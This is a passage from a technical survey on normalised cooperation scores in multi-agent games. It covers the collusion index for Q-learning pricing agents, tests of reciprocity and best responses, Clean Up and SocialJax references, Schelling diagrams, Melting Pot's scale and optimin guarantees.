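CoopEval's choice of (10, 10) as the high reference is sensible, because it is the only single outcome that both players prefer to universal defection. The theorem about cooperation covers (10, 10) but not (0, 20). Averaging the two players' scores hides this distinction, but a researcher can easily recover it by reporting the first player's score separately. That score is 1 when the players share every time, just above 0 when the second player takes as much as the first will tolerate, and −0.67 under permanent exploitation.

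## Does a score near the optimum show that agents have learned to reciprocate?

Agents can score near the optimum even if they would not retaliate against a defector. Researchers have studied this problem most closely with pricing algorithms, for which economists have a standard game, a standard score and several tests of how the agents respond to defection.

### The experiment behind the collusion index

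In the standard game, two firms sell similar products and set prices simultaneously each round. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many possible moves. The normalised score for this game, called the collusion index, is 0 when the firms earn the static Nash profit and 1 when they earn the joint-profit maximum, the most that a single owner of both firms could earn.

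The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, describe its design and repeat it on a large scale. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

*q*₁ = *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1).

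The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so firm 1 earns (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁. At the static Nash price of about 1.473, each firm earns 0.223 a round. Joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.925, where each firm earns 0.337.

Each firm sets its price by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. An entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices for each firm, there are 225 situations. After charging a price and earning a profit *π*, the firm replaces the old estimate *Q* with

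0.85*Q* + 0.15(*π* + 0.95*V*),

where *V* is the highest estimate in the new situation and 0.95 is the discount factor. At first the firm tries prices at random. It does this less and less often, and eventually it always charges the price with the highest estimate. One round of memory is enough to answer a price cut with a price cut.

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and his co-authors found that the trained firms earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion. They then forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both prices later returned to their old level. Calvano and his co-authors concluded that the algorithms had learned to reward high prices and punish low ones. If so, a high index would be a sign of reciprocity.

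### Prices or profits?

Some researchers calculate the index from prices instead of profits. The two versions agree at 0 and 1 but not elsewhere, as these values for the standard market show:

| Price charged by both firms | Index based on prices | Index based on profits |
|---|---|---|
| **1.473 (static Nash)** | 0 | 0 |
| **1.70** | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **1.775** | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| **1.925 (joint-profit maximum)** | 1 | 1 |
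| **2.10** | 1.39 | 0.80 |

Profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and flattens near the joint-profit maximum, so the first half of the price increase yields about 70 per cent of the extra profit. Above the price that maximises joint profit, the price-based index keeps rising while profit falls. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, notes that some GPT-4 agents in an earlier study by Fish and colleagues charged more than this price.

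Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a mean of 0.668 on the price-based index over 1,024 trained pairs. If both firms charge the same steady price, this is equivalent to about 0.87 on profits, which is close to the 85 per cent in the original experiment.

Conversely, different behaviour can produce similar numbers. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) trained Q-learning agents in the same market and used the profit-based index. Its mean rose from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95. The 0.65 is close to the other study's 0.668, but if two firms hold the same steady price, it equals only about 0.45 on an index based on prices. The 0.20 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, less than two steps above the Nash price on their grid of 15 prices.

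Two firms that pick from the 15 prices at random score about 0.5 on either index, so a score of 0.5 is not evidence that firms learned to collude. Firms that score 0.20 have learned to undercut each other.

### One score for two firms

The usual index averages over the firms, so it can hide one firm exploiting the other. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, use a generalised mean to reduce this problem. For two firms, they average the square roots of the individual scores and square the result. For a negative score, they use minus the square root of its absolute value.

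Their examples are the first three rows of the next table. In the last row, one firm charges 1.925 and the other charges about 1.66, its best one-round reply.

| Individual scores | Average | Generalised mean | Geometric mean | Worst-off firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1, 0.1** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **0, 0.2** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **−0.1, 0.3** | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.10 |
| **−0.19, 1.65** | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.19 |

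The last pair looks more collusive by the ordinary average than the agents trained by Eschenbaum and Meylahn, although one firm earns less than it would under competition. The geometric mean counts negative scores as zero, so it gives this pair the same score as two competitive firms. The generalised mean gives a score between the other two. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of mean is subjective.

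Their formula also needs a small correction to restore the sign after squaring the final average. As printed, it gives two firms that each score −0.1 a joint score of +0.1.

### What happens after a forced price change

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each of their 1,024 pairs for two million rounds and then switched learning off. Like Calvano and his co-authors, they forced one firm to cut its price for one round. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98.2 per cent of pairs both firms returned to their earlier prices or to the same repeating price cycle. On average this took 4.7 rounds. The cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, because the discounted losses in later rounds were larger than the immediate gain.

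This looks like successful punishment, so they also forced one firm to raise its price to the joint-profit maximum. In 960 pairs the rival again cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. The rival responded to a move towards cooperation much as it had to a defection. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern in the same market. It does not rule out a punishment scheme, because a firm could punish any departure from an agreed price. But it is hard to call this reciprocity in the sense of answering cooperation with cooperation.

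The return to high prices also has a simpler explanation. Once learning is turned off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one pair in the next round. There are only 225 price pairs, so play must eventually settle on a steady pair or a cycle. Of the 1,024 trained pairs of firms, 914 had only one such end point. After any disturbance, these firms had to return to the prices they had been charging.

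To see how much of this was due to training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70.4 per cent of trials, taking about 14 rounds on average. Trained pairs returned in 99.2 per cent of trials and took about 5 rounds. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but a return alone is weak evidence that the agents learned to punish.

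Pairing trained firms with new partners tests reciprocity more directly. When trained firms met a grim-trigger partner that started at a cooperative price, 77 per cent of them undercut it within four rounds. This triggered permanent punishment, and they never returned to cooperating. A firm that had learned to answer cooperation with cooperation would have kept its price up. When firms from different training runs met, the mean price-based index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

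Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment policies by hand, one that forgives and one that never does. Both fit in a table as small as the agents', so the agents could have learned to punish in this way, but they did not.

### Finding the best deviation

A forced price cut tests only one deviation. Suppose that, in the running prisoner's dilemma example, A always cooperates, and B retaliates for exactly one round whenever A exploits it, then cooperates again regardless of what A did in that round. The pair cooperates in every round and scores 1.

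If an experimenter forces A to defect once, A gains 1 point. B defects in the next round, where A gets 0 instead of 2, and then cooperation returns. At a discount factor of 0.8, the later loss is worth 1.6 points, so defecting once leaves A worse off. But A can do better by always defecting. B would then alternate between cooperating and retaliating, and A would earn 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, a discounted average of about 2.11 points a round instead of 2. The one-round test does not detect this because it makes A cooperate while B retaliates.

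A best-response test searches every policy open to the player. In the pricing game, the researcher holds the partner's table fixed, which leaves a one-player problem with 225 situations. Dynamic programming starts with a guess at the value of each situation, finds the best price in each one given these values, recalculates the values, and repeats until they converge. The best-response gain is the resulting profit minus what the firm earns with its learned policy.

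In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one firm could gain by deviating. That count includes gains too small to matter, so the size of the gain is more informative. The average gain was 17.5 per cent of the firm's discounted profit, and the median was 16.2 per cent. In the standard market, 17.5 per cent is roughly half the difference between the static Nash profit and the joint-profit maximum. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best reply.

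These results seem to contradict Calvano and his co-authors, who reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the test explains the difference. As they read it, the earlier test checked whether a firm could gain by changing one price in a situation that occurred and then returning to its own policy. That would establish a best reply if the test covered all 225 situations, but a test of only those that occur can miss a profitable plan that leads into other situations and stays there, as in the example with A and B.

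Shorter training also explains part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but a sizeable gain remained.

They conclude that prices stay high because the firms never try the profitable deviations. This slightly overstates the evidence, because in most pairs the rival's response makes a single price cut unprofitable, which may help to stabilise prices against a firm that experiments only briefly. That response would not stop a firm that planned several rounds ahead.

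A best-response test is most useful together with the score. The absence of a profitable deviation is not evidence of cooperation by itself, because two players who always defect cannot gain by deviating either. But if two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate in every round and neither has a profitable deviation, each player's policy must respond to what the other does, since otherwise each could defect without consequences. A test for subgame perfection has to repeat the search for profitable deviations from every situation, including those that never occur in normal play.

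### High scores where retaliation is weak or impossible

Eschenbaum and colleagues let each pricing algorithm see its own previous price but not its rival's, so it couldn't retaliate against a price cut. Yet in some of the markets they tested, this restriction made collusion survive when the algorithms met rivals they had not trained with. Algorithms that could see both prices had fitted their policies too closely to the rival they trained with, while the restricted ones had to learn simpler patterns.

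Retaliation can also be a weak threat because the game is about to end. Friedrich and colleagues model two airlines that sell a limited number of seats over 20 rounds, with no memory of earlier flights. Backward reasoning from the known last round leaves competitive pricing as the only Nash equilibrium, although the usual proofs of uniqueness don't hold when seats are limited. Agents trained with two deep-learning methods, PPO and DQN, nevertheless had average scores of 0.43 and 0.23. The DQN agents' prices rose during the episode and then fell near the end, which suggests that they had learned the advantage of defecting late without reasoning all the way back to the first round.

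When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to change its price, the other reacted only slightly. The deviating agent neither gained nor lost over the episode, and its rival lost 0.2 per cent of its profit. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the agents' policies as reward and punishment, partly because an agent generally charges less after its rival has cut its price. But this punishment is a weak deterrent because it leaves the deviating agent no worse off.

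Agents built on language models allow another kind of test because they write down their plans. Garra reports that Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. The agent then charged higher prices. This is evidence, which a score cannot provide, that expecting retaliation can raise prices. The test does not establish that the rival would have retaliated.

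### Looking for punishment in the policies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for signs of punishment in the structure of the policies, without calculating profits. They draw each pair of prices as a point, with an arrow to the pair that follows it. Every path ends in a steady price pair or a cycle. If firms punish deviations, many paths should pass through a low-price point before returning to the high prices.

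They first worked this out in a version of the game with only three prices, for which they know all 101 equilibria that arise as the discount factor varies. In the fully collusive equilibria, most paths pass through a single point on their way back. In the competitive ones, firms tend to go straight to the low price. They then measured the same features in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents. The collusion index tended to be higher when more paths passed through a single point (correlation 0.67). Among pairs that scored above 0.8 at a discount factor of 0.95, the point shared by the most paths typically lay on 223 of the 224 possible paths.

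This is compatible with punishment but doesn't establish it. The diagram contains no profits, so it cannot show whether deviating is profitable. As Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out, a bottleneck may also reflect an arbitrary response in a situation the agents rarely encountered in training. The correlation compares the diagrams with the collusion index, which doesn't indicate why profits are high.

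In the three-price game, equilibria with reciprocity can also have low scores. Twenty-eight of the 101 equilibria score 0, but in 27 of these a grim trigger keeps firms at a high price if they start there. These equilibria score 0 because the score describes the outcome that most starting points lead to. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that learned policies rarely had this form.

### Does a longer memory lead to collusion?

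A learning rule can favour some equilibria over others, which affects what a high score means. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies this mathematically for firms that choose quantities instead of prices. The firms learn by testing beliefs rather than by Q-learning. Each firm holds a belief about its rivals' policies, plays a nearly best reply to it, and then checks the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If it passes, the firm usually keeps it, and is less likely to replace it the more profit it expects.

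The firm with the lowest expected profit is therefore the most likely to disturb the current arrangement. When such disturbances and errors in the checks become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria in which the worst-off firm earns as much as possible. These equilibria tend to be collusive because collusion can raise every firm's profit.

A longer memory can't lower the worst-off firm's expected profit in the selected equilibrium. A firm that remembers four rounds can ignore the oldest and follow any policy that uses only the last three, so the longer memory keeps all the old equilibria and may add better ones. Actual profits can differ slightly from expected ones because the firms' beliefs are not exact.

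Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" if the firms are patient, have long enough memories and observe each other accurately, and if the learning rule has suitable settings. Under these conditions, every long-run outcome gives the worst-off firm more than the lowest static Nash profit. If the firms are identical and equal output maximises their joint profit, the index can come arbitrarily close to 1.

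In this model, a high index goes together with approximate equilibrium, so it is better evidence about incentives than it is for Q-learning. The result may not carry over to Q-learning, where a longer memory also makes learning harder. With 15 prices, remembering two rounds instead of one increases the number of situations from 225 to 50,625, and the agents would see most of them rarely or never. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found something similar when they enlarged the table by adding prices. With the same amount of training, the price-based index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Wang and Wu's firms avoid this problem partly because they know the game and test their beliefs in coordinated phases, which real competitors might be unable to do.

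### Customers are not players

Even perfect reciprocity between firms can harm their customers, and the collusion index doesn't take customers into account. We can include them by calculating consumer surplus, the value customers get from their purchases beyond the price they pay. In the standard market, consumer surplus is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula.

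| Price charged by both firms | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Sum | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (production cost)** | 0 | 1.176 | 1.176 | −1.95 |
| **1.473 (static Nash)** | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 | 0 |
| **1.925 (joint-profit maximum)** | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 | 1 |

Moving from the Nash price to the joint-profit maximum raises the firms' profits by 0.229 but leaves their customers 0.388 worse off. The "social optimum" of the game between the firms is therefore worse than its Nash equilibrium for firms and customers combined. If customers are counted too, the best price is the cost of production, where the firms' index is −1.95.

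But collusion doesn't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies two sellers in an online shop who each choose a price and a bid for the advertising slot at the top of the page. Some customers look only at that slot. When the sellers compete, they bid against each other for it, and the advertising costs push up their prices. The more customers look only at the top slot, the higher the bids and prices become.

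Colluding sellers would bid almost nothing, because one of them gets the slot anyway, and would choose the price that maximises their joint profit. This price is above the competitive one, as in the standard game, if few customers look only at the top slot, but below it if many do, because the saving on advertising then matters more.

Q-learning agents behaved as the model predicted. When all customers looked at every product, the average price was 1.7, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47. When a large share looked only at the top slot, the agents' prices fell below the competitive level. Zhao and Berman also examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon. Prices tended to be lower where high search costs coincided with signs of heavy algorithm use. This fits the model but does not prove that coordination on advertising caused the lower prices.

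A price-based index is misleading when the collusive price is below the competitive price. Suppose the competitive price is 2.00 and the collusive price is 1.90. If the sellers charge 1.95, the index is (1.95 − 2.00)/(1.90 − 2.00) = 0.5. In the standard game, a score of 0.5 would mean that customers pay more than under competition, but here they pay less. If the two prices are equal, the index is undefined. An index based on profits avoids this problem, because the sellers earn more at the joint optimum than under competition even when they charge less, but it still does not show whether customers gain or lose.

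### The case for the index as a first screen

The index is easy to calculate once the references are known, and it detects high prices, which are likely to be a competition authority's first concern. In the standard market, customers pay the same high price whether the firms would punish a price cut or have never tried one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the high prices in their experiment are real and harmful, but they object to treating these prices as proof of a punishment scheme.

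The reason matters when choosing a remedy. An authority could try to make threats ineffective if firms use them to keep prices up. But if two algorithms have merely settled into a shared habit, changing one may be enough to break it, at least for a while. Calvano et al. found that when firms with new partners kept learning, profits initially fell to about 20 per cent of the possible gain, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

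A researcher who controls the agents can therefore start with the index and run the more demanding tests only on pairs with high scores. Forcing one agent to defect, and separately to concede, shows whether its partner responds differently to the two. Pairing an agent with new partners shows whether its behaviour depends on the pair it trained in, and a best-response test shows whether cooperation survives when the partner maximises its own payoff. Low-scoring pairs need occasional checks too, because a pair that includes a grim trigger can also score 0.

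Screening a real market is harder because the reference points depend on costs, demand and the number of competitors, which an outsider may not know. In the market studied by Friedrich and colleagues, the competitive price is 1.471 if the airlines have plenty of seats and 1.693 if each has 440 seats per round. The joint-profit maximum is 1.925 in both cases. A fare of 1.80 has a price-based index of 0.72 if the authority ignores the seat shortage and 0.46 if it accounts for it. With still fewer seats, the competitive and collusive prices coincide, and a high fare is not evidence of collusion.

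## What stands in for the references in games too large to solve?

Clean Up is a standard test of cooperation among learning agents. Several agents move around a grid with an orchard and a river. They earn points only by collecting apples, but waste builds up in the river, and apples stop growing if nobody clears it. Cleaning takes time away from harvesting, and everyone can collect the apples that grow as a result, so each agent earns more if the others do the cleaning.

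Researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas. The conflict resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but it is spread over many moves that change the environment. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides these games into public goods dilemmas, such as Clean Up, where individuals make sacrifices to provide something everyone shares, and commons dilemmas, where they use up a shared resource. Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma because its apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby.

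In the pricing game of the previous section, a program could find a firm's best reply by checking 225 situations. Clean Up is far too large for this. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes versions of both games for agents based on language models. In its version of Clean Up, five agents each choose among eight actions, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations in each of up to 400 steps. In one published log, an agent had seen 37 river cells. Even if each cell could only be clean or dirty, these cells would have about 137 billion possible patterns, before counting apples and agents. Agents also see only the part of the grid around them, so a good policy must use what they saw earlier. The exact algorithms for repeated games cannot solve such a game.

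The game also has no move called "cooperate". Cleaning a dirty river helps the group, but a fifth agent who joins four others at a nearly clean river is wasting time. Researchers therefore label whole policies, rather than single actions, as cooperative or defecting, and they usually estimate the reference points by training agents.

### Training agents to find the two ends

The usual approach is to train the same algorithm twice. In one run every agent receives the group's total reward, and the result stands in for the social optimum. In the other, each agent receives only its own reward, and the result stands in for the Nash equilibrium.

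Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents both ways, and at three sharing ratios in between, in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine environments. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent values a point earned by a partner at half a point of its own. The table shows the average returns in Clean Up and the normalised scores they give with two ceilings.

| Sharing ratio | Return | Score if 970 is the ceiling | Score if 1,780 is the ceiling |
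|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (own reward only)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.25** | 1,260 | 1.30 | 0.71 |
| **0.5** | 1,780 | 1.84 | 1 |
| **0.75** | 1,310 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| **1 (group reward)** | 970 | 1 | 0.54 |

Agents trained on the group's reward earned little more than half as much as those that counted their partners' points at half value. Group reward gives agents the right goal but makes it harder to learn how to reach it. The total rises whenever anyone eats an apple, so an agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions helped, and it can do well while contributing nothing. Guo, Shi and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive eases this problem. The group-reward agents cleaned about 110 river tiles and the best partial-sharing agents about 107, so too little cleaning does not seem to explain the difference in earnings.

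Partial sharing also beat group reward in three of the other eight environments, though sometimes by only a few per cent.

Apart from sampling error, this kind of estimate can be too low but not too high, because no policy can earn more on average than the true optimum. A ceiling that is too low inflates the scores of all agents above the low reference. Coopetition-Gym's best fixed action has the same bias. Researchers should therefore use the best policy that any method has found, even if its training was partly selfish. Measuring that policy again on fresh episodes is worthwhile, because the best of several noisy results is probably partly due to luck.

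The rules of a game sometimes set an upper limit on the score. Five agents that can each eat one apple per step cannot eat more than 2,000 in 400 steps. But this limit is too loose to be much use, since the agent in the published log ate only 15 apples in its best completed trial.

### How a better run changes old results

Suppose selfish agents earn 100 points in a commons game, and agents trained on the group's reward earn 400. Two algorithms, X and Y, earn 340 and 250. Another team later trains agents on the group's reward for longer, and those agents earn 600.

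| | Payoff | Score with a ceiling of 400 | Score with a ceiling of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm X** | 340 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| **Algorithm Y** | 250 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **First joint run** | 400 | 1 | 0.60 |
| **Better joint run** | 600 | 1.67 | 1 |

All the earlier scores shrink by the same factor, (400 − 100)/(600 − 100) = 0.6, although no agent has changed its behaviour. X still beats Y in this game, but the order can change in an average over several games. If X scores 0.4 and Y scores 0.6 in a second game whose references stay the same, the revision lowers X's average from 0.60 to 0.44 and Y's from 0.55 to 0.45, which puts Y ahead. Studies should therefore publish the raw payoffs and the references so that others can recalculate the scores.

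### What selfish training estimates

The low reference can be too high or too low. Selfish learners adapt to partners who are also changing, and Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that such training may not converge. Even if it does, the agents may not be in equilibrium. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes selfish learners that settled on low rewards in a mushroom-collecting game, although each would have gained by switching to a cooperative policy. The paper calls this outcome an equilibrium, but it cannot be a Nash equilibrium if one agent can gain by switching alone. Using it as the low reference would give other agents credit for gains that self-interest alone could have produced.

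The opposite error is also possible. In a commons game, selfish agents that are still unskilled may leave apples to regrow because they harvest slowly. If training stops then, the low reference will be set too high, and other agents will look less cooperative than they are.

The result also depends on what "selfish" means. In SocialJax's mushroom game, agents trained on their own reward earned 232, and agents trained on the group's reward earned 398. Agents that the paper labels "individualistic" earned only about 6. Their training reward included a penalty that grew with the angle arctan(*others' average reward / own reward*), so they did best when the others earned nothing, which is closer to hostility than to selfishness. On a scale from 6 to 398, the agents trained on their own reward would score 0.58 instead of 0.

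A hand-written policy avoids the uncertainties of training. For their commons game, Guo, Fang and colleagues wrote a greedy program that eats apples as quickly as possible. This reference is easy to reproduce but is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium. Teams of each of the eight language models they tested beat the program, but only the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol teams did so clearly, and every team used up the orchard before the end of the trial. The study has no jointly trained high reference. The hidden rules of its games change from one episode to the next, and training agents to adapt to them is still an open problem. Without a high reference, we don't know what share of the possible gain the models achieved.

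### Schelling diagrams

Before measuring cooperation, a researcher should check that the game is a dilemma. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. For CoopEval's three-player public goods game, we can calculate both curves exactly:

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
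|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from cooperating** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Payoff from defecting** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 points more, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate (1.5) than if all defect (1). Researchers call the motive to defect fear if defecting earns more when few others cooperate, and greed if it earns more when most others cooperate. A sequential social dilemma has at least one of these motives. Each player must also earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player alone cooperates.

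In larger games, each curve needs a policy to represent it. Guo, Shi and colleagues used agents trained on group reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and an agent gained by defecting if enough others cooperated, an incentive called greed. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single defector did severe damage by eating the last apples in a patch, after which the patch never regrew.

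Guo, Fang and colleagues created the two policies by instructing one model, GPT-6 Luna, to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In their version of Clean Up, a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector did when everyone defected, but a lone defector among four cooperators earned more than a cooperator did when everyone cooperated. The curves must therefore cross. If all five players start as defectors and switch one at a time for as long as switching pays, they stop with between one and four cooperators, and nobody then gains by changing policy. Universal defection is not an equilibrium between these two policies, so using it as the low reference would give agents credit for cleaning that selfish players would do anyway. The exact crossing point is uncertain because there were only three episodes for each team composition.

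A Schelling diagram can also show that a supposed dilemma is not one. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* examines an environment that appeared to reward selfishness at the group's expense, but the diagram showed that total welfare was highest when one player defected. Using welfare under universal cooperation as the ceiling would therefore have set it too low.

Similar plots work for human players, whose policies nobody has labelled in advance. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), people who contributed less than the rest of their group earned more, but groups that contributed more earned more overall.

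A diagram covers only the policies it plots. An agent that cleans only while others do their share is neither of the two types, so the diagram cannot show whether reciprocity would sustain cooperation. Any weakness in training also affects the curves. For example, SocialJax's "cooperators" in Clean Up come from the same kind of group-reward training that produced the low return of 970.

### Players with unequal stakes

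*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studies dilemmas in which some players earn more than others from the same behaviour. A Schelling diagram then needs a separate pair of curves for each type of player. Its definition of these dilemmas applies the usual conditions to each player separately, including 2*R* > *T* + *S*, but this does not guarantee that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Suppose A's payoffs *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are 18, 10, 5 and 0, and B's are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both players meet every condition, but the total is 12 when they cooperate and 18 when A exploits B.

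Demir and colleagues propose scaling each player's reward to that player's own range, from *S* = 0 to *T* = 1. Mutual cooperation is then worth 10/18 ≈ 0.56 to A and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 to B, or 1.22 in total. Exploitation totals 1 + 0 = 1, so mutual cooperation is now better. This holds in any game that is a prisoner's dilemma for both players, because 2*R* > *T* + *S* places each player's *R* above the middle of their range.

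In a large game nobody knows the ends of these ranges, so the method uses the lowest and highest values of an agent's smoothed reward so far. If that reward has ranged from 0 to 4, a value of 4 counts as 1, but once the agent has reached 8, the same value counts as 0.5. An agent that has never experienced cooperation can therefore be at the top of its range while earning very little. Demir and colleagues use this scale in the training reward but report the results in ordinary points, so that the scale doesn't shift during evaluation.

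The study's baseline is agents that learn independently, each from its own reward. One test is Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours. In the standard version, every coin earns its collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the partner's colour takes 2 points from the partner. If both players collect equally many coins and ignore colour, gains and losses cancel and each player averages zero. The same is true in the version with unequal rewards, where independent learners ended up near zero. With the adjusted fairness terms, both players learned to take only coins of their own colour. The study reports no ceiling from jointly trained agents, but the share of own-colour coins has a maximum of 1.

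### Approximate tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich had already trained cooperative and selfish policies for Coins in 2017, but they combined the two into a single agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Stastny and colleagues later extended. The agent punishes a partner by temporarily playing the selfish policy. To estimate what the partner gains by defecting, it simulates the rest of the game many times, starting half the simulations with the partner's actual move and half with the move the cooperative policy would have made. The estimated gain is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two sets.

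Judging a partner by its gain is important because many different sequences of moves can be equally cooperative. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a grim trigger that treated any unexpected move as defection. It did no better with a copy of itself than the selfish policy did:

| Average payoff with a copy of itself | Coins | Modified Pong |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative policy** | 68 | −1 |
| **Approximate tit-for-tat** | 63 | −2 |
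| **Grim trigger** | 2 | −7 |
| **Selfish policy** | 2 | −7 |

Approximate tit-for-tat scores 0.92 in Coins and 0.83 in Pong on the scale from the selfish to the cooperative policy. Its payoff can serve as an estimated reciprocity reference, though it may not be an equilibrium payoff. In Coins, a new selfish learner trained against this agent learned to cooperate, while one trained against the purely cooperative policy learned to exploit it. This is good evidence that the retaliation works, although the learner may have missed a better reply that a full best-response test would find.

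Pong is also useful because we know its social optimum exactly. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so each goal lowers their combined score by 1. The optimum is therefore for neither to score, which gives each player 0, while the cooperative policy averaged −1. Using the true optimum as the ceiling instead of the cooperative policy lowers approximate tit-for-tat's score from 0.83 to 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

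### Melting Pot's scale

Melting Pot tests how well trained agents deal with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios. A scenario typically places the agents under test among a "background population" they have never met. The main measure is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the background players.

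Agapiou and colleagues estimate rough limits on the score in each scenario by running two other agents in it. The upper limit comes from an "exploiter", which trains in the test scenario, and the lower limit from an agent that moves at random. In some scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so there is no usable scale. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of a Melting Pot contest, uses scores normalised by the range of the 2022 baselines. The worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 1, so an agent that does worse or better than all of them falls outside that range.

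These end points are empirical, so a better-trained exploiter would raise the upper one. Keeping the 2022 range makes later results comparable, but a score of 1 then marks a past result rather than a limit.

A score of 1 stands for the exploiter's payoff, not the social optimum. Suppose one tested agent plays the prisoner's dilemma from the running example against a background population. If the others always cooperate, an exploiter learns to defect and earns 3 points a round, while a random agent earns 2.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 2, so it scores (2 − 2.5)/(3 − 2.5) = −1. If the others play tit-for-tat, the exploiter learns to cooperate and earns 2 in the long run, while the random agent earns 1.5. The agent that always cooperates still earns 2, so it now scores (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1.5) = 1.

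Exploiting unconditional cooperators therefore earns a high score. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the background players' average return as a secondary measure, which would reveal the exploitation because these players earn 0 points a round from the exploiter and 2 from the cooperator.

A ceiling estimated by training agents together would not solve the problem, because it applies to agents playing with the partners they trained with. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

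## Can cooperation be measured without choosing one equilibrium?

When the references are estimated by training agents, the choice of equilibrium depends on the training algorithm. Several researchers have proposed measures that need no single low reference, but each requires a different choice instead, which is sometimes easier to defend.

### What a player can count on

Two agents that always cooperate earn more than the Nash payoff, but either would do badly against a partner that exploited it. Ismail (2023), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, therefore judges a set of strategies by what each player would still earn if the others switched strategies for their own gain. A player's guarantee is its lowest payoff when each other player either keeps its strategy or switches to one that would earn it more if it alone switched. A set of strategies is an optimin if no other set raises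 one player's guarantee without lowering someone else's.

In a single round of the running prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation guarantees each player 0, because the partner gains by defecting. Mutual defection guarantees 1 and is the only optimin. The picture changes if the players know that the game lasts 100 rounds:

| Both players use | Payoff per player | Most damaging profitable deviation by the partner | Guarantee |
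|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 200 | Defect in every round | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 200 | Defect in the last round only | 198 |
| **Always defect** | 100 | None | 100 |

The first two pairs have the same payoff, but one has the highest guarantee and the other the lowest. Tit-for-tat guarantees almost twice as much as constant defection, even though constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome when the last round is known.

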